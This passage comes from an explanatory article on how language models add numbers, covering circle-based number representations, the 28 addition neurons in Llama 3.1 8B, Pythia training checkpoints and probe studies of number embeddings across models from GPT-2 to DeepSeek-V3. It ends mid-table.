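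They then used the probes to change the answer. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To steer it to 6, they moved the vector on each circle to the position

(α × r × cos(360° × 6/T), α × r × sin(360° × 6/T))

where T is the period, r is the original distance from the centre, and α is a scaling factor. If later layers use these circles, the answer should become June. On average, steering moved the probability to the intended answer in all four tasks, although the probes had never seen a month, weekday or hour during training.

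However, the researchers used a scaling factor of 10, so the steered vector was ten times as far from the centre as the original. Results also varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The circles influence the answer, but at their normal size they don't seem to override everything else that affects it. Goodfire, which published a summary of the research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

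The weekday results need an extra assumption about how Llama numbers the days. If Monday is 1, three days after Wednesday is 3 + 3 = 6. But patching such questions into plain sums gave answers 4 too high, in this case 10. The researchers therefore counted Monday as 5 when they patched in the other direction. For steering, counting Saturday as 0 gave the most consistent results, but they had no good explanation for this.

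The two numberings may agree. Steering for weekdays used only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and on these the numbers 0 to 6 have the same positions as 10 to 16. If Monday is 5, then 10 to 16 are Saturday to Friday. But the researchers chose both numberings to fit the results, so the weekday evidence is weaker than the evidence for months and hours.

### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that produce the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output vector, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, lies in the answer subspace:

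score = length of the part inside the subspace / length of the whole vector

Only 28 neurons scored above 0.4 for plain sums, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that MLP. Sixteen neurons passed the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these, an hours neuron, were among the 28. The researchers chose the threshold by eye, so the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

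They then either set the activity of the 28 neurons to zero, or kept those neurons and set all the others in the layer's MLP to zero:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months (adding 1–12) | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays (adding 1–7) | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours (adding 1–24) | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums (numbers 1–100) | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

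For plain sums, removing 28 neurons lowers accuracy by about 70 percentage points, while removing the thousands of others in the same MLP lowers it by fewer than 10. Most errors in the second case are on sums of two large numbers. The researchers think the threshold left out some neurons with long periods, which would help the model get the size of the answer right.

These neurons are only part of an adding circuit. Both experiments left the attention heads and all the other MLPs intact. Llama still gets 24 percent of sums right without the 28 neurons, far above guessing, so other parts of the model must contribute. Nikankin and colleagues found important neurons throughout the second half of the closely related Llama 3 8B, and many of those probably turn the sum into token scores after layer 18.

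The 28 neurons also matter when the wording changes. Removing them reduced accuracy from 95 to 50 percent on questions like "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?" Research on Llama 3 8B also points to a shared core. Naganna and colleagues found that the neurons for symbols, word problems and code overlapped most when they counted only the 50 to 100 most important in each layer, and overlapped less when they included less important ones. Goodfire suggests that training encourages such reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters for all its tasks.

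### 18 + 4 as arrows

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-10 group fires in a pattern that repeats whenever the sum increases by 10, and its output vector points mostly along the period-10 circle. Each group therefore writes to its own circle and barely affects the others. Individually, many of these neurons would look like the remainder heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, but together the neurons in each group compute a position on a circle.

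For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, and its positions on four of the circles are:

| Circle | 18 | 4 | Remainder of 22 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| T = 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| T = 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| T = 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |

Each neuron contributes an arrow on its circle. The neuron's output vector fixes the arrow's direction, and the arrow's length depends on how strongly the neuron fires. If the activity is negative, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of a group's arrows points roughly to the correct remainder.

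For example, suppose one neuron's arrow on the period-5 circle points to 1 (72°) and another's points to 3 (216°). If both fire equally, the combined arrow points to 2 (144°), although neither neuron's own arrow does. If the first neuron fires more strongly, the combined arrow moves towards 1. Llama has six neurons in this group, so it can reach all five positions without a separate neuron for each.

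The numbers 22 and 2 have the same position on each of the four circles in the table because they are 20 apart. With only these circles, the model couldn't choose between 22:00 and 02:00 when answering a question about hours. The period-50 circle separates them, with 22 at 158° and 2 at 14°.

The smallest circle, with period 2, helps distinguish neighbouring numbers such as 21, 22 and 23, which are close together on the largest circle. Only two of the 28 neurons belong to the period-2 group. One fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other fires when two even numbers give an even sum. They push the vector in opposite directions. Removing just these two neurons in the months task moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours. The parity neurons therefore help select the exact answer from a range that the other circles have already narrowed down.

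### Multiplying two readings

Llama's gated MLPs give these neurons a way to combine two numbers that GPT-J's plain MLPs lack, which is to multiply two readings of the residual stream. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, the product then scales the neuron's output vector:

neuron's contribution = f(gate reading) × second reading × output vector

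The nonlinear function f keeps large positive values nearly unchanged and reduces large negative ones to almost zero.

In the hours task, the two readings of neuron 8887, from the period-5 group, depend on different inputs. The gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. The second reading is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as 6 or 11. For six hours after 15:00, both readings are high, so the neuron fires strongly. The sum is 21, which also leaves a remainder of 1. Five hours after 16:00 also gives 21, but neither reading is high, so the answer has to come from other neurons in the group.

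Feucht and colleagues call this a split pattern, and about 17 of the 28 neurons have it in the hours task. The rest have a mixed pattern, in which both readings respond to both inputs.

The trigonometric identities in the Clock algorithm need products such as cos x cos y. Nobody has isolated this multiplication in GPT-J, but a split neuron in Llama could do it directly, with one reading for each factor. The researchers suggest that the split pattern helps the model use multiplication in this way, but they don't show that the neurons compute these particular products.

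The account is less tidy for plain sums, where all 28 neurons have the mixed pattern. Mixed neurons can still multiply the two inputs. If both readings were cos x + cos y, for example, their product would be

(cos x + cos y)² = cos² x + cos² y + 2 cos x cos y

The last term is the product the identity needs, and other neurons would have to cancel the two squares. But a mixed neuron might instead respond to a sum that earlier layers have partly computed. The low interchange accuracy for the two numbers before the MLP, at 62 and 64 percent, is consistent with this. It could also mean that 16 directions are too few to separate the numbers from 1 to 100, since the other tasks have at most 24 starting points. The best evidence for how gated neurons combine two inputs therefore comes from questions about the time rather than sums like 47 + 38.

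### The weaker helix fit, and other models

Given these results, Llama probably still uses circles, despite the weaker helix fit. A small group of neurons writes the sum onto circles, and plain addition mostly fails without those neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that gated MLPs had led Llama to use a modified or additional algorithm. In the calendar and clock tasks, gating seems to change how the model combines the inputs, but the result is still a set of positions on circles. The large scaling factor in the steering experiment suggests that these circles don't capture all of the sum's representation, so choosing better periods may not fully improve the fit.

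Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and warn that other models may not share the mechanism. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning. It used distributed alignment search on Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 12B, and ranked the directions in each subspace by how closely they matched the Fourier features. Swapping only the 11 best-matching directions achieved about 84 percent of the effect of swapping the whole subspace in Llama, but only 23 percent in Gemma. Steering along the circles made the intended number the top answer 52 percent of the time in Llama and about 5 percent in Gemma, which was close to chance.

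Gemma 4 12B does arrange its answers in a circle by last digit, so such a circle in another model would not show that the model adds as Llama does. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, while Llama writes any number up to 999 as a single token, so the difference in how they add may come from tokenization or training rather than from Gemma's slightly larger size.

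## Pythia across training and across sizes

The Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size than a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 4 12B. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained all the Pythia models on the same text with the same basic design. The main ones range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI also saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. After a few very early checkpoints, it saved one every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. The model processed about 2.1 million tokens in each step, or 300 billion in total.

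Checkpoints of one model allow a stricter test of persistence than separate models do, because researchers can follow the same neuron from step 50,000 to step 143,000 and check whether it keeps its role.

### Heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B

Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know whether the bag of heuristics was Pythia-6.9B's main method from the start or replaced an earlier one. They examined the model every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to 143,000.

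Each heuristic neuron in the finished model was traced back to the checkpoint where it first had the same label. Some already had it at an early checkpoint, and the share rose gradually over later checkpoints.

The earlier checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that the finished model lacks. To measure their contribution, the researchers calculated the faithfulness of each checkpoint's circuit twice, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those the finished model shares. The shared neurons accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. The rest came from neurons that later lost their role, perhaps to others that respond to the same patterns.

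The researchers then looked for a competing mechanism, using the same prompt-specific knockout as in Llama. At each checkpoint, they took 50 problems the model could solve for each operation and switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fit the problem. Switching off 25 brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while switching off random heuristic neurons reduced it much less. If another mechanism had been able to produce the answers by itself at step 23,000, the model should still have solved many of the problems.

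This is good evidence against a separate backup mechanism, but weaker evidence that the whole procedure stayed the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helical representation of the sum in Pythia-6.9B, and the late heuristic neurons could be using it as input. If training changed how earlier layers build that helix, the late neurons could keep their labels and the knockouts would do the same damage. The results also cover only problems the model can solve, which excludes most additions and nearly all subtractions in this format.

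### Before step 23,000

Nikankin and colleagues started at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. By then the model had processed about 48 billion tokens, a sixth of its training. Any replacement that happened while the model was learning to add would already be over, just as replacement was largely over in the toy network once that network could solve unseen pairs.

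Earlier Pythia checkpoints are available, but these experiments need correct answers from the model. Researchers can instead study what a model answers before it has learned a task. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict the language model's choice from how often each name had appeared in training so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values.

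In small models trained for the study, the choice depended first on frequency, then on position, and finally on the true values. The same order appeared in OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For country areas, the 32-billion-parameter model began to rely on the true values after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion, while the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did.

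The frequency phase was brief. At the first public checkpoint of the 32B model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included most of the questions asking for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues suspected that the phase had begun earlier, so they repeated the start of the 1B model's training. Frequency dominated within the first 200 steps for most of the tasks.

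A language model can therefore replace one strategy with another before its first public checkpoint. But the two early strategies are ways of guessing, not methods for comparing quantities, and the evidence comes from the models' choices rather than their internal components. A model that cannot yet add might similarly guess common numbers without ever having a different method of addition.

Pythia's accuracy shows that it was still learning arithmetic well after step 23,000. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) reports that at step 28,000, the 12-billion-parameter model did best on adding and subtracting within 5. By step 57,000, it answered 37 percent of these questions correctly, and its other best results were on word problems with numbers up to 20.

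The paper that introduced the models, *Pythia* (2023), reports how much their accuracy at multiplication depends on how often the numbers appear in the training text. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap between frequent and rare numbers, in percentage points, was:

| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
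| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

A small gap may just mean that a model can hardly multiply, since the gap can only be large if the model solves many of the problems with frequent numbers. The finished 12B model's gap of 75.6 points means that it solved at most 24.4 percent of the problems with rare numbers. We would not expect so large a gap if more training and more parameters had led Pythia to a procedure that works equally well for any pair. But a model with a general procedure could still fail on rare numbers if it represents them poorly.

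### Same steps, different heads

Pythia models learn to compare years much earlier than they learn to add. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, includes a greater-than task in which the model continues text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is correct. This ability appears soon after the model has processed about 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learn it at roughly the same rate.

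The researchers also studied three language tasks: choosing the right name, the right pronoun and the right verb form. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

In Pythia-160M, the main attention head for continuing a series, such as 11 to 12, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while a head in a later layer developed it. The model's performance on the greater-than task did not fall.

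Tigges and colleagues used the name task to test whether the procedure had changed too. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Some heads detect that John appears twice, others pass this information on, and a last group copies Mary or lowers John's score. For each step, the researchers measured how much of the total effect came from the expected heads. The last group accounted for more than 70 percent throughout training, and the heads in the earlier steps generally accounted for more than 50 percent. The same steps appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest lacked one type of head.

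The evidence for a stable procedure therefore comes from the name-choosing task, not the year-comparison task. Tigges and colleagues warn that results might differ for harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions. Addition could be one of these tasks.

The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for names and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. Larger models have more heads and MLPs, so a larger circuit may still be the same share of the model.

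The trend may also be specific to Pythia. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined the circuit that continues repeated text. The circuit spread over more components in larger Pythia models, but in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, two to six ablations were enough to break it across a 14-fold range of sizes. If arithmetic circuits behave similarly, the number of components in one model family won't predict the number in another.

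### Successor heads

Attention heads that continue a series are the closest to an arithmetic component that researchers have found across a wide range of model sizes. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for them in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2. They gave each head the vector for a token, taken after the first MLP, and converted the head's output directly into token scores. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it scores "Tuesday" above every other day. To count as a successor head, it must pass for more than half of a set of tokens that includes the numbers 1 to 200, number words, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

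The researchers studied the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B in detail. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few recurring features, to find the feature that mattered most for predicting the next item. On average, 58.5 percent of the numbers with a given last digit had the same most important feature. One such feature is present for 2, 32 and 172, and also for "second", "twelve" and "February".

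Two other methods gave evidence of the same features. A linear probe trained only on numerals to read the last digit also gave the right result for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and letters. Among the 16 neurons in the first MLP that mattered most for this task, the most common firing pattern repeated every 10 numbers.

A model a fifth the size of Pythia-6.9B has the information that the period-10 circle carries. The smaller model also treats February as 2, much as Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8 when it adds months. This suggests that larger models have the same feature as smaller ones and use it for more tasks.

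However, the successor head cannot do general addition. It always adds one, so its weights only need to map each remainder to the next. To compute 47 + 38, a model has to combine two numbers that both vary, and in GPT-J and Llama the MLPs do most of the combining. Successor heads are good evidence that small and large models share a representation, but they don't show that the models share a method of addition.

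### Other families

Models also learn skills in a fairly consistent order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 projects, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and multistep arithmetic came late. But models that learn arithmetic at the same stage can still do it differently.

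OLMo 2 provides the clearest possible exception to the persistence of number features within one family. Kadlčík and colleagues measured these error rates on sums of numbers below 500:

| OLMo 2 model | Errors in addition | Wave pattern in the number embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 22.21% | yes |
| 7B | 1.12% | yes |
| 13B | 0.21% | yes |
| 32B | 0.05% | little |

From 1B to 13B, the larger models seem to extend the smaller models' mechanism, using the same kind of feature with fewer errors. The 32B model may use a different feature instead, or it may build the waves after its embeddings.

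A different approach is to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, scored the importance of every head and MLP in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and learned a mapping from these scores to the components of a 3-billion one. They then kept the components with the highest predicted scores and measured faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes:

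| Circuit in the 3B model | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the 1B model | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Found directly in the 3B model | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Random mapping | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The predicted circuits did better than the ones the researchers found directly, but those were hardly better than random. The mapping for addition came from other tasks, including subtraction. The two models' components may also correspond because both models derive partly from Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, the predicted circuit was as faithful as the direct one when mapped from 1B to 3B, but only half as faithful from 1B to 8B and about 30 percent as faithful in Qwen2.5.

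The most direct claim that one mechanism replaces another as models get larger also concerns Qwen2.5. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) tested multiplication in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how large the problems could get before each model made mistakes. This limit barely moved between 1.5B and 7B, rose slightly at 14B and grew steadily at 32B and 72B. The larger models' errors were also less random and more concentrated on arithmetically difficult problems. The paper interprets these results as a shift from memorisation to algorithms.

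The error pattern is evidence against pure memorisation in the larger models. It doesn't show what mechanism they use instead, because a bag of heuristics could also fail mainly on difficult problems. It also doesn't show that the smaller models memorise, since an imprecise procedure can produce scattered errors too.

### Training after the main run

Developers usually fine-tune a model after training it on general text, and this could also change how it adds. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared addition and subtraction circuits before and after fine-tuning. Most of the new components were in the middle and later layers, and the connections changed most in the middle layers. These changes alone don't show whether the model's procedure for arithmetic changed.

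*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) follows Olmo 3 7B through three stages of post-training: imitating example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model added numbers of two, four and six digits, and could write out its steps. Probes recovered the carried digits about equally well after the first and last of these stages.

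The written working changed more clearly. When Dalton gave the earlier versions the last model's working, they also answered more accurately than they did with their own.

Dalton tested whether the model uses the carries that the probes read by trying to change a carry with distributed alignment search in 64 pairs of problems. The intervention produced the predicted answer in only 1.6 percent of cases after the first stage and 12.5 percent after the last. Activation patching never produced it.

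## Number representations from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu et al.) covers the widest range of model sizes, comparing eight released models from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). It examines only the models' number embeddings, before the first layer processes them, and tests which remainders a linear probe can read from them. It does not trace how the models add.

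### A wave without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues prove that a strong wave of period 10 in a model's number embeddings doesn't show that the model groups numbers by their last digit. A linear probe can read the last digit only if the embeddings contain a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, but it may fail even when that wave is very strong.

Their proof uses a very simple embedding, which puts each number at one point on a line:

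position = 5 × last digit + B × the number formed by the other digits

For 47, this is 5 × 7 + B × 4. The constant B sets how much the other digits matter. With a small and a large value of B, some of the positions are:

| Number | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 30.12 | 154 |
| 47 | 35.12 | 159 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 155 |
| 51 | 5.15 | 160 |
| 57 | 35.15 | 190 |
| 947 | 37.82 | 2,949 |

With the small B, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and the numbers ending in 8 start at 40. A linear probe can divide the line into ten intervals, one for each last digit, and classify every number correctly. With the large B, 47 lies between 50 and 51, and every last digit appears all along the line. Ten intervals are then far too few to separate the digits, so the best linear probe gets about 11 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

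The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases. Its strength depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit, and these averages are 5 apart whatever B is. A probe also needs numbers with the same last digit to stay close to their average position.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, most of them with about 300 million parameters. They trained each probe on some of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested it on the rest. To make different remainders comparable, they adjusted the accuracy for guessing:

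score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A score of 0 means chance accuracy and 100 means perfect accuracy. For the last digit (T = 10), 91 percent accuracy gives a score of 90. The comparison included a Transformer, the design used in GPT-2 and Llama, and two recurrent networks, the recent Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM, which dates from the 1990s. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward.

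| Source of the number representation | Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 | Mod 2 score | Mod 10 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | yes | about 0 | about 0 |
| Raw token frequencies | yes | about 0 | about 0 |

For the last row, Fu and colleagues represented each number by how often it occurs in the training text, without using a network. This alone produced the waves, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than 47 or 51.

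The LSTM's period-10 wave was even stronger than the Transformer's, but the numbers within each group were so spread out that the groups overlapped. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the scores to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10.

Periodic patterns in a model's embeddings are therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything about remainders. This does not undermine results from interventions, such as the filtering experiments on GPT-2 XL or the patching of GPT-J's helix.

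### Scores from 124 million to 671 billion parameters

All eight released models have readable remainders as well as waves. Their scores are:

| Model | Parameters | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 4 | Mod 8 | Mod 3 | Mod 9 | Mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
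| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
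| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

Scores slightly below zero mean the probe did no better than guessing. The two Mamba models are not Transformers, so the results don't depend on the Transformer architecture.

Remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 can be read almost perfectly from every model, across a 5,400-fold range of sizes. These are also the easiest remainders to find from a number's decimal form, because they depend only on the last digit. The remainder mod 4 depends on the last two digits, and mod 8 on the last three. Mod 3 and mod 9 depend on the sum of all the digits, and mod 7 has no comparably simple rule.

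DeepSeek-V3 stands out on the hardest moduli. It scores 84.4 on mod 7, where no other model exceeds 5.7, and 92.0 on mod 9, compared with 10.5 for Llama 3 8B. This is consistent with DeepSeek-V3 extending the number representation found in earlier models, since the old remainders stay readable alongside the new ones.

However, the evidence for the new remainders comes from a single model, and the table includes no models between 8 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 also differs from the others in its training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Such text contains many lists of multiples, factorisations and exercises on divisibility, which could teach a model of any size about divisibility by 7 and 9.

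Mod 3 scores rise with size among the three Llamas (34.3, 73.7 and 99.8), but not across all the models. Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 with about a third of the parameters of Llama 3 8B, while Falcon-Mamba-7B scores only 48.5. The rise among the Llamas may also have a cause other than size, because Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B and trained them to match the outputs of the 8B and 70B models, according to NVIDIA's model documentation. If Llama 3.1 8B has the same readable remainders as Llama 3 8B, the smaller models may have lost mod 3 in pruning, rather than being too small to learn it.

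Mod 4 doesn't rise steadily either, since Llama 3 8B scores lower than both of the smaller Llamas.

Fu and colleagues also tested the seven models other than DeepSeek-V3 on numbers up to 999,999, which take up two or three tokens. They probed the last token halfway through each network. Mod 10 scores were at least 98 in every model, but this test is fairly easy because the last token always contains the last digit. Mod 1000 is harder when the last token has only one or two digits, since the model must bring in digits from an earlier token. Mod 1000 scores ranged from 88.4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 99.0 in GPT-2 XL, and GPT-2, the smallest model, scored 98.1. Scores for mod 7, which depends on every digit, stayed at chance.

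### From embeddings to sums

A number has the same embedding in a sum, a date or a recipe. The embedding of 47 can't contain the result of 47 + 38, because the model hasn't yet combined 47 with anything. The table therefore supports extending the findings to larger models only for the input features.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes a model in which a probe could read the last digits of two input numbers but did barely better than guessing on the last digit of their sum. Barman, Naim and Asher fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on addition and probed the position from which it produces the answer. The probe's accuracy was 87.0 percent for the last digit of one input and 98.1 percent for the other, but only 12.7 percent for the last digit of the sum, where guessing gives 10 percent.

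The fine-tuned model nevertheless got 94.4 percent of sums right when the numbers had no more digits than those in its training. It must work out the last digit at some point, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't read or at a later position. When Barman and colleagues added training that encouraged the model to represent numerical structure, a probe could read the sum's last digit 84.8 percent of the time, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

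Nobody has reported whether DeepSeek-V3 uses the extra remainders in addition, and a remainder mod 7 has no obvious use in adding decimal numbers.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues changed the training data of their 300-million-parameter Transformer to find out how models acquire readable remainders. In some versions, they kept the text unchanged but restricted which earlier tokens the model could attend to. In others, they altered the numbers.

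| Training condition | Mod 10 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | about 0 |

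The random replacements kept each number as common as before, and the waves still appeared in every condition. So the waves require only information about how often each number occurs, while readable remainders require information about where numbers occur.

Much of that information comes from the words around a number. The model scores 45.0 even when it sees only one number at a time and can't compare numbers with each other. For example, "st" follows 21, 31 and 41, and "nd" follows 22, 32 and 42, so learning to predict these endings could lead a model to group numbers by last digit. Seeing other numbers in the text also helps, raising the score from 45.0 to 77.2.

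*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how text can produce circles and waves in model representations. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that a simple word-embedding model trained on such text will arrange the months in a loop, without doing any arithmetic. The loop largely survives even without sentences that mention two months together, because many other words also vary with the season.

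This explains smooth loops and slow waves better than the periods 2, 5 and 10. Karkada and colleagues found that two months or two years appear together in text less often the further apart they are, which produces waves that get steadily weaker as their frequency increases. For period 10 to stand out among numbers, numbers with the same last digit must also be used in similar ways in text, as they are when written as ordinals.

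The training method matters as well. Training the Transformer on the same text with a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) lowered its mod 10 score from 85.4 to 72.1. Parameter count isn't what limits these scores, since the Transformer scored 63.5 at best on mod 5, while the original GPT-2, with fewer than half as many parameters, scores 98.5.

During training on ordinary text, the waves and the probe scores rose together smoothly, without the sudden switch from memorised answers seen in the toy network. We would expect this if models refine one representation throughout training, but it doesn't rule out changes in how later layers use that representation.

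Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. Readable remainders may be the reason, but random replacement also removed everything else that text teaches about numbers, such as their relative sizes.

### Models trained only on addition

In separate experiments, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter Transformers from scratch on addition alone, using tokens of up to three digits. For 123,847 + 45,638 = 169,485, the model produces the last token of the answer by adding 847 and 638 mod 1000, dropping the thousand from 1,485 to leave 485. The first token, 169, is 123 + 45 plus the carried one, also mod 1000.

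Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, a representation that encodes a number mod 1000 can easily encode its remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 too. These networks use the same vectors to represent input numbers and to score possible answers, so the task shapes the embeddings directly. In models trained on numbers of up to nine digits, scores for mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect with both optimizers.

When two numbers and their sum each fit into a single token, the sum never wraps around. After roughly 1,000 passes over about 500,000 different pairs, models trained on such sums still had remainder scores near chance. One model never learned to solve unseen pairs. Another, with the same optimizer but a different random initialization, learned to solve them through grokking, like the toy network, so a model can learn to add without readable remainders in its embeddings.

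These two tasks differ in number length as well as in tokens, so Fu and colleagues ran a further test with six-digit sums only. The model developed readable remainders with three-digit tokens but not with tokens of up to six digits. However, the second tokenizer has far more number tokens, so each one appears less often, which could also make them harder to learn.

A related experiment separates the effects of input and output tokenization. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer networks on three-digit sums, with either whole numbers or single digits as tokens on each side of the "=" sign. When networks wrote the answer one digit at a time, units first, probes at the "=" position could recover only the units digit. When networks wrote the whole answer as one token, probes there could recover information about all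 three digits by the last layer. Changing the input tokenization made little difference.

This affects comparisons between model families. Gemma, which writes its answers digit by digit, may represent less of the sum at "=" than Llama simply because it doesn't need the whole answer yet. Fu and colleagues' table can't include such models, because a model that splits numbers into digits has no single embedding for 47.

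### Similar waves and correct answers

Štefánik and colleagues compared the waves in the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. When they ranked each model's waves by strength, the 63 strongest had the same periods in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave a perfect match, but the match is still striking because random word tokens showed nothing similar. Waves can come from token frequencies alone, so their probe results are better evidence of usable representations. Probes trained on one middle layer usually worked on other middle layers too, which suggests that a model keeps roughly the same format for numbers through most of its depth.

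In Llama 3.2 3B, wave-based probes recovered the correct result more often when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. In a test on three models, moving their internal vectors towards the wave pattern for the correct result corrected up to 30 percent of their multiplication errors and 42 percent of their division errors at the best layers and settings.

Because the correction supplies the right answer, it shows that later layers can read a result in this format, but not that imprecise waves caused the original mistakes. The probes found the correct result at some layer for a substantial share of the errors, including 26.3 percent of the multiplication errors in Llama 3.2 3B, though checking every layer gives a probe many chances to be right by luck.

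For addition, the earlier study by Kadlčík and colleagues links mistakes to the input numbers. They counted how many of the wrong sums included a number that their wave-based probe had misread:

| Model | Wrong sums with a misread number |
|---|---|
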